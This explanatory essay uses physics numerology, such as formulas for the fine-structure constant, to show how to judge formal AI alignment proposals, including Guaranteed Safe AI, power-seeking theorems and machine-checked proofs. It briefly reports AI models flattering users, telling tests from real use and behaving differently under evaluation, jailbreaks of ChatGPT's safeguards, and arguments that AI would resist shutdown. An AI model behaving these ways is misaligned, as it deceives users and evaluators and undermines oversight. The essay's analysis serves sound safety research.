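# Telling rigorous formal alignment proposals from mathematical numerology

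## Numerology in physics and mathematical claims in AI alignment

In physics, numerology means proposing a formula for a measured number without a working explanation of why the formula should hold. Physicists have seen many such formulas. Most led nowhere, but a few turned out to be early signs of a real theory, and over time physicists developed habits for judging them. Some newer proposals for making AI systems safe rest mainly on axioms, theorems and derived thresholds, and the same habits may help readers decide how much the mathematics establishes about actual AI systems.

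### Alignment and the appeal of proof

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. A common definition covers a system's goals and values as well as its behaviour. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, note that scientists still do not know what coherent goals or values today's systems have, if any, so most current research deals with behaviour alone. In practice, developers train a system on something they can measure, which stands in for what they want. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) defines the alignment problem as the gap between the two. For example, a chatbot trained to win users' approval can learn to flatter their opinions. Unlike most tasks, proving a precisely stated theorem leaves almost no gap when a sound proof checker decides success, because passing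 the checker then means having a valid proof.

A formal alignment proposal is a proposal for making AI systems act as intended that rests mainly on mathematical definitions, theorems, derived quantities or proofs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines, also mathematically, which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or gives an upper limit on the probability that it does not. The British research agency ARIA funds such work through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, some of its teams are designing formal languages for world models, specifications and the certificates that connect them.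 More modest efforts include *Formal Alignment*, a series of posts on the web forum LessWrong that aims to define alignment precisely enough for mathematicians to verify whether a given mechanism would achieve it.

The demand for proofs comes largely from the limits of testing. Developers hire red teams to try to provoke bad behaviour, and these teams do find failures, but when they find none, they may simply have missed something. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT, which went through months of detailed evaluation, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its public release. Even a long record of success is good evidence only while conditions stay the same. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without needing help, its failure rate is probably low on those roads, but that may change once human drivers get used to such cars and start driving more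 aggressively around them.

More capable systems make this worse. Tests on today's models may not cover what a stronger successor can do. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also found that models had become more likely to distinguish test settings from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared the behaviour of six OpenAI models in safety tests and in comparable production situations. All six behaved worse in the tests. The researchers had not expected this, and it is less alarming than the reverse, but it still means that the test scores were a poor measure of behaviour in use.

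A proof covers every case within its scope, including cases that nobody thought to try. Dalrymple and colleagues point to civil engineering as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a deeper theoretical understanding later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The precedent is encouraging, but engineers could check their theory against a large number of bridges, and nothing comparable exists yet for advanced AI. Casper and Mindermann conclude that current formal methods cannot give strong assurances about the behaviour of today's most capable AI systems. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) adds that known computational limits are an obstacle to any general procedure for certifying alignment in open-ended use, but it leaves room for guarantees about restricted systems.

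### Constants, errors and free parameters

The numerical values of most physical quantities depend on the choice of units. The mass of a proton is one number in kilograms and another in pounds. But the ratio of a proton's mass to an electron's is about 1836.15 in any units, because the units cancel. Physicists call such a number a dimensionless constant. Coincidences that involve units are much less interesting. *Surprises in numerical expressions of physical constants* (Amir, Lemeshko and Tokieda, 2016) points out that 42 days contain exactly 10! seconds (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 10). We learn nothing about nature from this, because people chose the length of the second.

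The dimensionless constant that has attracted the most numerology is probably the fine-structure constant, written α. It sets the strength of electromagnetism, that is, how strongly charged particles and light interact:

α = e² / (4πε₀ħc) ≈ 1/137.036

Here e is the elementary electric charge, ε₀ the electric constant, ħ Planck's constant divided by 2π, and c the speed of light. Arnold Sommerfeld introduced α in 1916 to explain the fine splitting of hydrogen's spectral lines. In the atomic model of the time, α is the speed of the electron in its smallest circular orbit divided by c.

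Nobody has found an accepted way to calculate α from first principles. Jentschura and Nándori (2014), in *Attempts at a determination of the fine-structure constant from first principles*, reviewed the main attempts and judged that a viable formula remained "extremely elusive". There is also reason to doubt that 1/137 is a special number, because α grows with the energy at which physicists measure it, as NIST's *Current advances*, a page from the US standards institute, explains. At an energy corresponding to the mass of the W boson, a heavy elementary particle, α is about 1/128. Anyone who derives 1/137.036 from pure mathematics would also need to explain why the mathematics gives the low-energy value.

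Every measurement has an uncertainty, which scientists usually express as a standard error. They compare two values by measuring the gap between them in standard errors. NIST gives an example with two independent ways of obtaining α. The results differed by 29 parts in a billion and the standard error of that difference was 24 parts in a billion, so the gap was 1.2 standard errors, well within what chance would produce. A gap of many standard errors rules a value out, however many digits agree.

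In the same example, α is a free parameter of quantum electrodynamics, the theory of charged particles and light. This means that the theory does not determine α's value, so people can set it to fit the data. Physicists chose the α that made the theory's expression for a small magnetic property of the electron agree with experiment, so that agreement could not count as a success for the theory. The support came from the second route, which used electrical measurements on a thin layer of electrons at about one degree above absolute zero. By then α was no longer free, and the two values could have disagreed. A theory with many free parameters can fit many different results, so fitting any one of them is weaker evidence for it.

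### A formula with an explanation and one without

The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the total power that a black body, an ideal absorber and emitter of radiation, gives off per unit of surface area. At absolute temperature T the power is σT⁴, where

σ = 40.802624638… × k⁴/(h³c²)

with k Boltzmann's constant and h Planck's constant. The combination k⁴/(h³c²) is no surprise, because only that combination has the right units. The number in front is another matter. It equals 2π⁵/15, which looks like something a patient person with a calculator might have stumbled on.

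In this case there is a reason, and it comes from Max Planck's theory of radiation. According to Planck, the power emitted per unit area at frequency ν is

(2πhν³/c²) × 1/(e^(hν/kT) − 1)

per unit of frequency. To get the total, one adds up the contributions of all frequencies. Writing x for hν/kT turns the sum into

(k⁴T⁴/h³c²) × 2π ∫₀^∞ x³/(eˣ − 1) dx

The integral equals π⁴/15, and multiplying by 2π gives 2π⁵/15. The 15 and the fifth power of π follow from the shape of Planck's curve, so nobody had to choose them. Experimenters can check that curve separately by measuring how much a hot body radiates at each frequency.

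In 1951 the physicist Friedrich Lenz published a short note, which Amir and colleagues reprint in full. Lenz observed that the best measured ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's was 1836.12 ± 0.05, and that 6π⁵ is also 1836.12. The expression is as simple as Planck's prefactor and has the same power of π, but Lenz gave no reason for it. Amir and colleagues estimated how surprising the match was by listing all the numbers one can build from three familiar constants and two operations. Only about 1.2% of five-digit numbers appeared in their list, so they concluded that the coincidence should surprise us "at least mildly".

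Better measurements have since shown that the formula is not exact. By 2015 the measured ratio was 1836.15267245, with a standard error of 0.00000075, while 6π⁵ is about 1836.11811. The two agree to about one part in 50,000, but they differ by about 46,000 standard errors. If a theory had predicted 6π⁵, physicists could have asked whether it omitted a small correction. Without a theory, they cannot tell whether the formula is nearly right or the agreement is a coincidence.

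### Good's definition of numerology

In *A Quantal Hypothesis for Hadrons and the Judging of Physical Numerology*, the statistician I. J. Good defines a formula as numerological for a person who thinks that no one has explained it. A student who has never seen Planck's integral could reasonably call 2π⁵/15 numerological, and would stop doing so after working through the derivation. Someone who knows that an explanation exists but cannot follow it may, according to Good, either trust those who can or judge the formula by its simplicity and accuracy, as with any other numerology. Most people who read a long mathematical argument about AI safety are in this position.

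Good held that there is "no precise demarcation" between numerology and scientific theory, and did not use the word as an insult. One of Good's examples is William Prout's 1815 suggestion that all atomic weights are multiples of hydrogen's. The suggestion is false as stated, but in a 1960 table of 49 atomic weights, 27 lie within 0.1 of a whole number, compared with about ten expected by chance. Prout had noticed a real pattern long before anyone could explain that it arises because atomic nuclei consist of protons and neutrons of nearly equal mass.

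Since there was no sharp boundary, Good offered a list of questions to ask of a formula, adding that they "are not demands". Did the formula agree with experiment when its author published it? Does it agree with the latest results, and has its accuracy improved or worsened since publication? How complicated is it, and how probable did it seem before anyone looked at the data? Does it belong to a family of similar formulas that also work? Good combined some of the answers into a numerical score, but conceded that several of them rest on personal judgement.

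### Where the comparison is weak

A formula for the fine-structure constant, α, gives a number that physicists can check against a measurement accurate to many decimal places. Most alignment proposals instead give a guarantee, a specification, or a threshold beyond which a system becomes unsafe, and often the system does not exist yet. In that case, there is no measured value to compare with the result and no standard error for distinguishing a near miss from a failure.

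The mathematics also plays a different role. Lenz's formula was a guess about nature that measurement could show to be inexact, whereas a theorem follows from its assumptions and no experiment can overturn it. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) discusses a good example involving the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game where each player gains by betraying the other although both would do better by cooperating. A program called FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Mathematicians have proved that two copies of FairBot cooperate rather than wait on each other forever, and researchers have since checked cooperation proofs of this kind by computer. This is not numerology, but the proof does not show whether AI agents that do business with one another will resemble programs that can read each other's source code.

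Some formal work on alignment is open about the limits of its mathematics. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) proves that no algorithm can certify in advance, for every system, that a verified safety property will survive the system's next modification of itself. It also acknowledges that what a particular deployed system will do is an empirical matter, which no universal theorem can settle. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) derives conditions under which catastrophic outcomes are possible in a simplified model, and acknowledges that the model does not perfectly represent the problems people face today. Physicists also state the limits of their mathematics but, unlike alignment researchers, they can usually measure what it leaves unsettled.

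Measurement poses a further problem, because an AI model's behaviour, unlike an electron's charge, may depend on what the experiment is for. Hsu and Arnesen found that telling a model it was under evaluation made no significant difference to its performance, but telling it what the evaluation was testing did. Naming the correct objective and naming an incorrect one shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions. So even when an alignment proposal makes a testable claim about a system that exists, testing it takes more care than comparing two numbers.

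For these reasons, readers can use the physics cases to decide what to ask about an alignment proposal, but not to confirm the answers. The five checks below combine lessons from those cases, and no study has validated them on alignment proposals.

The first check is to state exactly what the proposal claims and what each symbol in it stands for in a real AI system. The second is to count the free parameters and the hidden choices, which are decisions about form, definition or data that can also adjust the result but aren't listed as parameters. Armand Wyler's formula for the fine-structure constant, α, is an instructive case. The third check is to look for adjustments made after the answer was known, like those Arthur Eddington made in deriving the same constant. The fourth is to ask what obtainable result would count against the proposal. The fifth is to weigh what the proposal predicted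 before the results were in, including the predictions that failed.

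## Stating the claim and its link to a real AI system

A reader can begin the first check before following the mathematics, by writing the proposal's central claim in one sentence and deciding whether it is a theorem, a specification, a conditional guarantee or an empirical prediction. The next step is to list the assumptions that connect the claim's symbols to a real AI system and to ask who could measure each of its terms.

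Stating the claim in a sentence is harder than it sounds because long formal papers tend to support several claims of different strength. A reader who has worked through the proof of a modest claim can easily end up believing a more ambitious one.

### Four kinds of claim

Suppose an engineer is designing a bridge, and K is a certain load. "In this set of equations, no load below K makes the structure collapse" is a theorem, and nothing that happens to a real bridge can make it false. "The bridge must not collapse under any load below K" is a specification, a precise statement of what a system must or must never do. A specification is neither true nor false, but it can be a poor description of what people want. For example, a bridge could satisfy this one and still sway enough to make everyone on it sick.

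"This bridge will not collapse, provided that the load stays below K and the steel is as strong as the supplier promised" is a conditional guarantee. It concerns a real object but gives no protection if any of its conditions fails. "No bridge of this design will collapse in the next fifty years" is an empirical prediction, which a single collapse in that period would refute.

The later checks do not apply equally to all four kinds:

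| Kind of claim | What would count against it | Later checks that apply |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem | An error in the proof | Hidden choices in the definitions; no experiment can refute it, and it has no predictive record |
| Specification | A case that satisfies it but that people would reject, or the reverse | Hidden choices; changes made after known failures |
| Conditional guarantee | A failure while all the conditions hold | All of them, aimed mainly at the conditions |
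| Empirical prediction | An observation that disagrees with it | All of them |

Many proposals make more than one kind of claim, which is fine if the author distinguishes them. It is a mistake to prove a theorem and then word the conclusion as a prediction. For example, the FairBot result is a theorem, whereas "AI agents will learn to cooperate" would be a prediction.

### Bridging assumptions

A bridging assumption links a symbol in the mathematics to something in a real AI system. Authors often leave these assumptions out because the proof works without them.

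Dalrymple and colleagues mention a calculation from safety engineering that shows how much can depend on a single bridging assumption. Suppose a self-driving car has two obstacle detectors, one using a camera and one using laser light, and each misses an obstacle once in a thousand times. If the failures are independent, both detectors miss the same obstacle once in a million times, because 1/1000 × 1/1000 = 1/1,000,000. The multiplication is correct, but independence is the bridging assumption, and fog could make it false. If the laser detector fails in half of the cases where the camera fails, they fail together once in 2,000 times, which is 500 times as often. The manufacturer could check this by recording how often both detectors fail at once.

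It is much less clear whether anyone can find assumptions that hold for advanced AI, and researchers disagree about it. In one long debate, a sceptic of safety theorems imagined a designer who assumes that the forces on a bridge will never exceed K and proves from this that the bridge cannot collapse. The bridge collapses anyway because of resonance, where small pushes at the right rhythm build up into large swings. A defender of the theorems replied that a correct proof would have covered resonance, because it follows from the equations of motion whether or not the designer thought of it. The defender considered this a major advantage of theory, since you need only a reasonable set of assumptions and don't have to know every way a system can fail. The sceptic answered that the designer had chosen K with wind and traffic in mind, and that true assumptions are very hard to find in a complicated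 environment.

The defender was right about the proof. If a theorem covers every pattern of force below K, then no such pattern can bring down the structure in the equations. But a designer who considered only steady forces has proved something narrower. The proof would not show that real wind comes in gusts, so someone has to measure the wind.

They also disagreed about what to do when trial and error is too expensive, as it is for a spacecraft going to Mars. The defender thought engineers need theory to know what tests on Earth imply about conditions they cannot reproduce. The sceptic agreed that people have to extrapolate, but did not think they needed theorems to do it. Programmers extrapolate to new problems all the time, and most never prove their code correct.

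### What a machine-checked proof certifies

A machine-checked proof is one in which a computer program, such as the widely used Lean or Rocq, has verified every step. An author writes the definitions, theorem and proof in a formal language, and a small core program called the kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows from what came before. It doesn't matter who wrote the proof. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) observes in *Prediction* that a language model can therefore produce nonsense without doing damage, because the checker will reject the nonsense and make the model try again.

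This is very useful for a proposal with hundreds of steps, which few people would check by hand. Once the kernel has accepted the proof, readers don't need to check the steps themselves, apart from a small chance that the kernel has a bug. They still have to judge everything the steps start from.

Some assumptions are easy to find. In Lean, an author can declare an axiom, which the kernel accepts without proof. When the Ethereum Foundation reviewed a verification claim about SP1, a system for showing that a program ran correctly, it went through the code and listed what the developers had assumed and what they had proved. The developers had also published their own list of assumptions. Some were standard, such as the correctness of Lean's kernel and of their translation of the official processor specification. Others were less common, including the consistency of the system's memory and the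 correctness of certain lookup tables.

Mistakes in definitions are harder to spot. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe one from a test of programs that translate ordinary mathematics into Lean. The researchers supplied the deliberately false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. In its translation, one program declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the translated statement has a valid proof that Lean could accept, even though it applies to no number.

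A definition can also be sensible but describe the wrong thing. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a formal verification company, report that researchers asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to formally describe part of a database called Etcd. This part uses a published method, Raft, to keep copies of the data in agreement. Claude more or less reproduced the description in the appendix of the original Raft paper. Claude's description passed every check but had little to do with how Etcd works. Across the leading models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% for correct syntax and about 46% for agreement with the code.

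Language models can now write the definitions, the theorem and the proof of an alignment proposal in one go. If nobody reviews the definitions, passing a proof checker shows only that the theorem follows from them.

### Proofs about 123 software libraries

Conventional software provides an example of a successful conditional guarantee. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner, Theorem, used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of ready-made code that other programs use.

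The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs to see whether any makes it crash. A fuzz test can cover only a tiny share of the possible inputs, because the number of different files of up to 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the researchers turned the expected outcomes of existing tests into mathematical statements about the compiled programs. Claude then wrote the proofs, and Rocq's kernel checked them. The work took a few weeks.

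The claim is that each of 239 test programs, given any input smaller than 64 megabytes, will finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, provided that the real computer behaves like the one in the model. The model describes a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory running a single-threaded program, which does one thing at a time, under a simplified version of the Linux operating system. Most laptops and phones use other types of processor, so their machine code differs from the code in the proofs.

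The guarantee also doesn't rule out wrong answers that don't cause a crash, or bugs in parts of a library that the test programs never reach. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a report in Russian, lists further risks outside the model: programs that do several things at once, code that loads other code while running, and faulty hardware. Even with these limits, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including one in a widely used library that allowed certain inputs to overflow the memory set aside for them.

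OpenNET also describes a good way to check a bridging assumption. Claude wrote an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, for a subset of the Python language, together with a proof that the interpreter follows a formal description of Python. The proof could not show that the description was right, so the researchers ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the several hundred differences were known edge cases. Neither the proof nor the experiment could have replaced the other, because they covered different parts of the claim.

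How much people have to take on trust varies between projects. In *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), AI agents proved security properties of the code behind the Signal messaging protocol. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor. Lean can check the proof, so a reviewer can concentrate on the 26,000 lines. That is still a lot of reading, but it is about 250 times less than the proof.

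Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to name the specific properties that have been verified instead of calling software "formally verified". He also thinks some software is much better suited to verification than the rest. He compares a database to a car's engine, which has a simple interface and clear rules, and the part that users see to the seat, for which there are guidelines and preferences but no formula. If he is right, most of what people want from an aligned AI system is closer to the seat, because helpfulness and honesty are much harder to define than a software crash.

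### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want conditional guarantees for AI systems that are as demanding as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants. Their central claim is that if the world model covers every effect that matters, the system will violate its safety specification with at most a stated probability. If the verifier can give neither a proof nor a reliable upper limit on that probability, they also accept an estimate of the limit that gets closer to the true value with more computing time. It is worth finding out which of these a project offers, because an estimate that will eventually be right may be far off when someone has to decide whether to use the system.

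The paper also makes the empirical prediction that researchers could plausibly build such systems and keep them competitive with ordinary ones. The definitions provide no evidence for or against this.

The guarantee depends on at least two large bridging assumptions. One is that the specification describes what people care about. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a specification that an AI system must never take an action that may plausibly harm a human. Making this precise would require formal definitions of harm and causation. They acknowledge that neither is easy to formalise in general, although theorists have proposed definitions of both. They suggest using several specifications at once, or a probability distribution over them, and would ideally have society decide through collective deliberation how much risk is acceptable.

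The other assumption is that the world model includes every possible future effect of the system that is relevant to the specification. Andrew Dickson, a critic of the approach, argued in 2024 that this assumption fails. Proofs are about symbols, and they apply to the physical world only as far as the model of it is accurate. The dangers that worry people most, such as engineered diseases, involve cells, bodies and societies, which nobody can model in enough detail. Even a perfect model would need measurements of the starting conditions that may be impossible to obtain. Dickson also doubted that AI would help build such models before the dangers arrived. A guarantee about a physical machine holds only as long as inspectors can confirm that no one has altered the machine.

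The usual reply is that a model does not have to be exact if its errors are on the safe side. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for this in their definition where feasible. Engineers who don't know the strength of a batch of steel can assume the lowest value consistent with their tests, and a proof that works for that value also works for any higher one. The definition also allows a set of world models instead of just one, so that the guarantee can hold whichever of them is correct.

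This answers part of Dickson's objection, but this kind of caution can rule out useful systems. If a model allows that any unfamiliar molecule might be deadly, a verifier cannot approve an AI system that helps chemists make new drugs, though it would easily approve one that refuses every request. So supporters need to show that their models are cautious enough to be true and still precise enough to let useful systems through. This seems achievable for a warehouse robot, whose speed and reach anyone can measure, but no one has shown how to do it for an AI system that advises millions of people.

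A guarantee of this kind would need the formal languages that ARIA is funding, but they do not settle the dispute about modelling the physical world.

### The power-seeking theorems

Many people worry that a capable AI system would resist shutdown whatever its goal was, because it could achieve nothing afterwards. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Alexander Turner and colleagues, 2021) formalizes part of this argument using a Markov decision process, a standard model of decision-making in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions. A reward function gives each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

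They defined the power that an agent has in a state s as

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward in state s itself, and V*(s) is the total reward an optimal policy would collect starting from s. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. E means the average over many possible reward functions, and the factor in front converts a total into an amount per step. So power is roughly how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over all the goals it might have.

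A small example shows why power and shutdown are related. An agent must choose between shutting down for good and entering a room with three exits, each leading to a different place where the agent will stay forever. Any four different rewards can be assigned to these four possible endings in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the highest reward in only six of them. In the other 18, an optimal agent that cares only about the long run enters the room. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the power of the shutdown state is 1/2 and the power of the room is 3/4, the average value of the largest of three such numbers.

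Turner and colleagues proved much more general versions of this. In environments with certain symmetries, where one choice keeps open copies of everything another choice leads to and more, optimal policies tend to make the choice that keeps more options open. "Tend to" is formally defined here and means, roughly, that for any reward function, this holds under at least half of the ways of rearranging its rewards among the states.

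This is a theorem, and as far as anyone knows it is correct. Many readers took it to predict that AI systems trained with rewards will seek power, but that prediction requires three further assumptions. The first is that training produces an optimal or nearly optimal policy. Researchers can test this in small games where they can calculate the best policy, but nobody can do that calculation for a large language model. The second is that the system's goal is typical of all those rearrangements. However, developers do not choose rewards at random, and they could reward a system for shutting down on request. The third is that the real environment has the right symmetries.

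Turner later rejected the inference because he no longer believed the bridging assumption about training. He had not found a mistake in the proofs. In 2022 he argued that reward in training strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that a system does not automatically come to want reward. If so, we may learn little about trained systems from a theorem about policies that maximise reward. Turner has since expressed regret about the 2021 paper, but he still stood by a follow-up with Prasad Tadepalli, which replaces optimality with the weaker condition that someone can redirect the decision-making process towards many different goals.

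Trained systems may still turn out to resist shutdown. Finding out takes experiments, and some other alignment theories do come with experimental tests.

### Definitions that pass the buck

The sceptic in the debate about bridges said a mathematical definition of safety would change their mind if it captured safety without "passing the buck". A definition passes the buck when it explains one difficult word with another that is just as difficult. For example, "An AI system is safe if it never causes harm" requires a definition of harm. If we instead say "An AI system is aligned if it does what people would want if they knew more and thought for longer", we still need to specify which facts they would learn, how long they would think, and what to do if they still disagreed.

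The sceptic also put the test more practically, asking whether you would trust a program that takes an AI system as input, has as much computing power as it needs, and prints "safe" or "unsafe". If no one can write such a program even in principle, some term in the definition probably still has no definite meaning. The sceptic accepted that the program might sometimes call a safe system unsafe, as long as this did not happen too often.

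The defender reasonably replied that every theory has to leave something out, and that choosing what to leave out is part of building it. For example, a theorist could treat a person thinking for a day as a mathematical function and assume that acting on the result is safe. If another theorem showed that a neural network can learn that function accurately, then a network trained to imitate the person would be safe too. The sceptic accepted that such assumptions are possible but expected at least one of them to be implausible in any realistic case. Neural networks consist of numbers and simple operations, and "a person thinking for a day" is hard to translate into those terms.

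Relying on a further definition is not always a fault. The proofs about software libraries do it as well, since "memory error" depends on a definition of which memory addresses a program may use, and that definition depends on a description of the processor, which an engineer can look up and test. An engineer cannot yet do the same for a definition that depends on "harm" or "what people would really want".

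Proposals that try to avoid defining human values can run into the same problem. One verification engineer has suggested that an AI system should instead identify the beings that matter by their capacity for well-integrated computation above a certain scale. This criterion is meant to include whole people but exclude their individual cells and the companies they work for. Specifying it may be easier than writing down everything that people care about, but "well-integrated" still needs a definition, and the engineer acknowledges that plenty of work remains on that.

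### A specification from five axioms

A proposal from April 2026 goes further and derives the values themselves. It starts from five axioms: something exists, everything is what it is, consciousness exists, nothing can both be and not be in the same respect at the same time, and things act according to their nature. The author argues that nobody can deny these without relying on them. For example, someone must be conscious to deny consciousness.

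The author derives 568 steps from the axioms. The argument is that a conscious being that can stop existing faces a choice between actions that sustain it and actions that do not, so whatever sustains it is valuable to it, and the standard for its choices is its own coherence with the axioms. A list of norms follows, including rationality, integrity, justice, property and truthfulness. The main theorem is that coherence leads to persistence and that the relation is monotonic, so more coherence always means more robustness. The author concludes that an AI system cannot remain both extremely capable and extremely misaligned, because if a conscious system stayed incoherent for long, its picture of the world would become less accurate and it would lose the abilities that made it dangerous.

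The list of norms is a specification. The safety claim is that a conscious AI system becomes less capable the longer it stays incoherent. This is an empirical prediction, even though it appears at the end of a derivation, so we need to know how to measure its terms.

If "monotonic" is meant in its exact mathematical sense, a system that is at least as coherent as another must also persist at least as well. The claim needs no units, but it does need a way to tell which of two systems is more coherent and which is more persistent. The author's published summary does not give one, and the obvious candidates lead to very different claims.

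If coherence means logical consistency, a system with accurate beliefs and a single destructive goal could be perfectly coherent, and the theorem would offer no protection against it. If it means following the listed norms, including truthfulness and justice, the claim is much more interesting and can be tested, for example by checking whether honest companies always outlast dishonest ones. A single fraudulent company that outlasted an honest one would show that the relation is not strictly monotonic. If coherence means whatever helps a system to persist, the theorem is true by definition, so no observation could conflict with it, and it gives no reason to expect that a dangerous system will fail.

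The author also presents two versions of the theorem, that coherence is necessary for optimal persistence and that more coherence always brings more robustness. The second does not follow from the first. People need oxygen to live, for example, but breathing pure oxygen at high pressure can kill them. Even if sustained incoherence does wear a system down, the summary gives no timescale, and a misaligned system that took ten years to decline could do a great deal of harm in the first year.

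The proposal deals with deception mainly through a definition. The author argues that today's AI systems are tools without intentions and that tools cannot deceive, so the problem of systems that only appear aligned during training disappears. But developers worry about a system that behaves well in tests and badly afterwards, which would be a problem whether or not anyone called it deception.

The author also reports that a second framework, based on physical tendencies instead of axioms, leads to the same central conclusion. This agreement is weaker support than it may appear, because one author built both frameworks and neither contains a measurement. The two routes to the fine-structure constant, by contrast, gave numbers that could have disagreed.

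To the author's credit, the summary lists points where the argument could be attacked. The author considers the step from being conscious to facing a fundamental choice the most vulnerable in the derivation, and accepts that some interpretations of quantum mechanics might challenge the axiom about causality. The author also admits that rejecting the usual view, that a highly intelligent AI system could have almost any goal, depends on defining ethics as extremely precise modelling applied to action. Readers who reject that definition have no reason to accept the conclusion.

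The author's most important admission is that nobody has yet translated the 568 steps into conditions that a computer could check. The author calls this the gap between derivations and predicates and describes it as an open engineering problem. However, engineers writing a check for "justice" or "integrity" would first have to decide what those words mean for an AI system, and the derivation was supposed to settle that.

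## Counting free parameters and hidden choices

When engineers decide what "justice" means for an AI system, they make a hidden choice. The second check is to add such choices to the declared free parameters and compare the total with the number of separate results the proposal gets right.

A formula with no adjustable parameters can still match a known value only because it was selected from many attempts. Suppose someone tries 1,000 formulas on a quantity known to three digits. Each has very roughly a one in a thousand chance of matching, so on average about one will. If the person publishes only that one, readers see an exact expression with no parameters, but the person did the fitting earlier by discarding the other 999. This can happen without dishonesty, because people rarely keep count of ideas that didn't work. It can also happen when 1,000 people each try one formula and only the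 person whose formula matches writes a paper.

Dattoli (2010), in *The fine structure constant and numerical alchemy*, built a formula for the fine-structure constant, α, from just two numbers, π and 137. It reproduces the measured value to the last significant digit, but Dattoli states that it has no physical motivation. The 137 comes from the measurement, so the formula starts with the first three digits already correct.

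### Wyler's formula

In October 1969 Armand Wyler, a young mathematician in Zurich, published a formula for α:

α = (9/(8π⁴)) × (π⁵/(2⁴ × 5!))^(1/4) = 1/137.03608245

The formula has no adjustable numbers. It came from the theory of symmetry groups. A symmetry group is a set of transformations that leave something unchanged, as rotations do with a sphere. Maxwell's equations, which describe light and electromagnetism, keep their form under a group called O(4,2), the conformal group. Wyler worked with a larger group, O(5,2), and with three geometric shapes related to it. D⁵ is a region in a space of five complex dimensions and has volume π⁵/(2⁴ × 5!). Q⁵ is a special part of its boundary, with volume 8π³/3, and S⁴ is the surface of a sphere in five ordinary dimensions, with volume 8π²/3. Jentschura and Nándori show how the formula combines them:

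α = 8π × V(D⁵)^(1/4) / (V(S⁴) × V(Q⁵))

Few people noticed the paper at first, but by August 1971 theorists were discussing it widely, as Lubkin (1971) reported in *A mathematician's version of the fine-structure constant*, a news article in *Physics Today*. The best measured value of 1/α was 137.03602, with a standard error of 0.00021, and Wyler's number was 0.3 standard errors away. Lubkin compared the accuracy of the measurement to the thickness of a sheet of paper in the length of a football field.

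The theorists Lubkin spoke to found the paper hard to understand, and many critics asked what the groups had to do with physics. One thought that even a correct formula would lead to nothing further, because it had no conceivable connection with the rest of physics. Another thought Wyler might well be right, since someone just playing with numbers would have very little chance of getting so close. A third didn't understand the theory but could not in good conscience disregard it.

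Wyler's formula agreed better with a newer measurement of 1/α than with the outdated value, 137.039, that the 1969 paper cited. If Wyler had chosen the formula only because it was close to 137.039, it would have had perhaps a 5% chance of also falling within one standard error of the newer value. This counts slightly in Wyler's favour, unless Wyler had already seen newer measurements without citing them.

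Nobody knows how many other expressions Wyler tried. *Noether's Theorem and its Complement* (2016), which defends the formula, reports that Wyler found it by accident while "playing around with some symmetric domains".

### Two replies in 1971

The theorist's view that playing with numbers would rarely produce such a good match could be tested. *Physics Today* printed several replies in November 1971. For one of them, *A new pastime*, Ralph Roskies had programmed a computer to form products of powers of 2, 3, 5 and π, with exponents from −5 to 5 that were whole numbers or fractions with a denominator of 2, 3 or 4. Wyler's formula, multiplied out and inverted, is one of these products. In less than 30 seconds the computer found five others within one standard error of the latest measurement, 137.03611 ± 0.00021.

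| Expression for 1/α | Value |
|---|---|
| 2^(19/4) × 3^(−7/4) × 5^(1/4) × π^(11/4) (Wyler) | 137.036082 |
| 2^(−19/4) × 3^(10/3) × 5^(17/4) × π^(−2) | 137.035938 |
| 2^(−13/4) × 3^(17/4) × 5^(2/3) × π^(5/4) | 137.036163 |
| 2^(2/3) × 3^(7/3) × 5^(11/3) × π^(−7/2) | 137.036120 |
| 2^(5/3) × 3^(−8/3) × 5^(5/2) × π^(7/3) | 137.036007 |
| 2^(8/3) × 3^(3/4) × 5^(−1/2) × π^(8/3) | 137.036289 |

Each exponent can take 61 values, so the family contains 61⁴, or about 14 million, expressions. It still leaves out many simple formulas. Another reader, E. D. Reilly, had already pointed out that 4π³ + π² + π is 137.03630, which was also within one standard error. This formula is a sum, so a search through products could not have found it.

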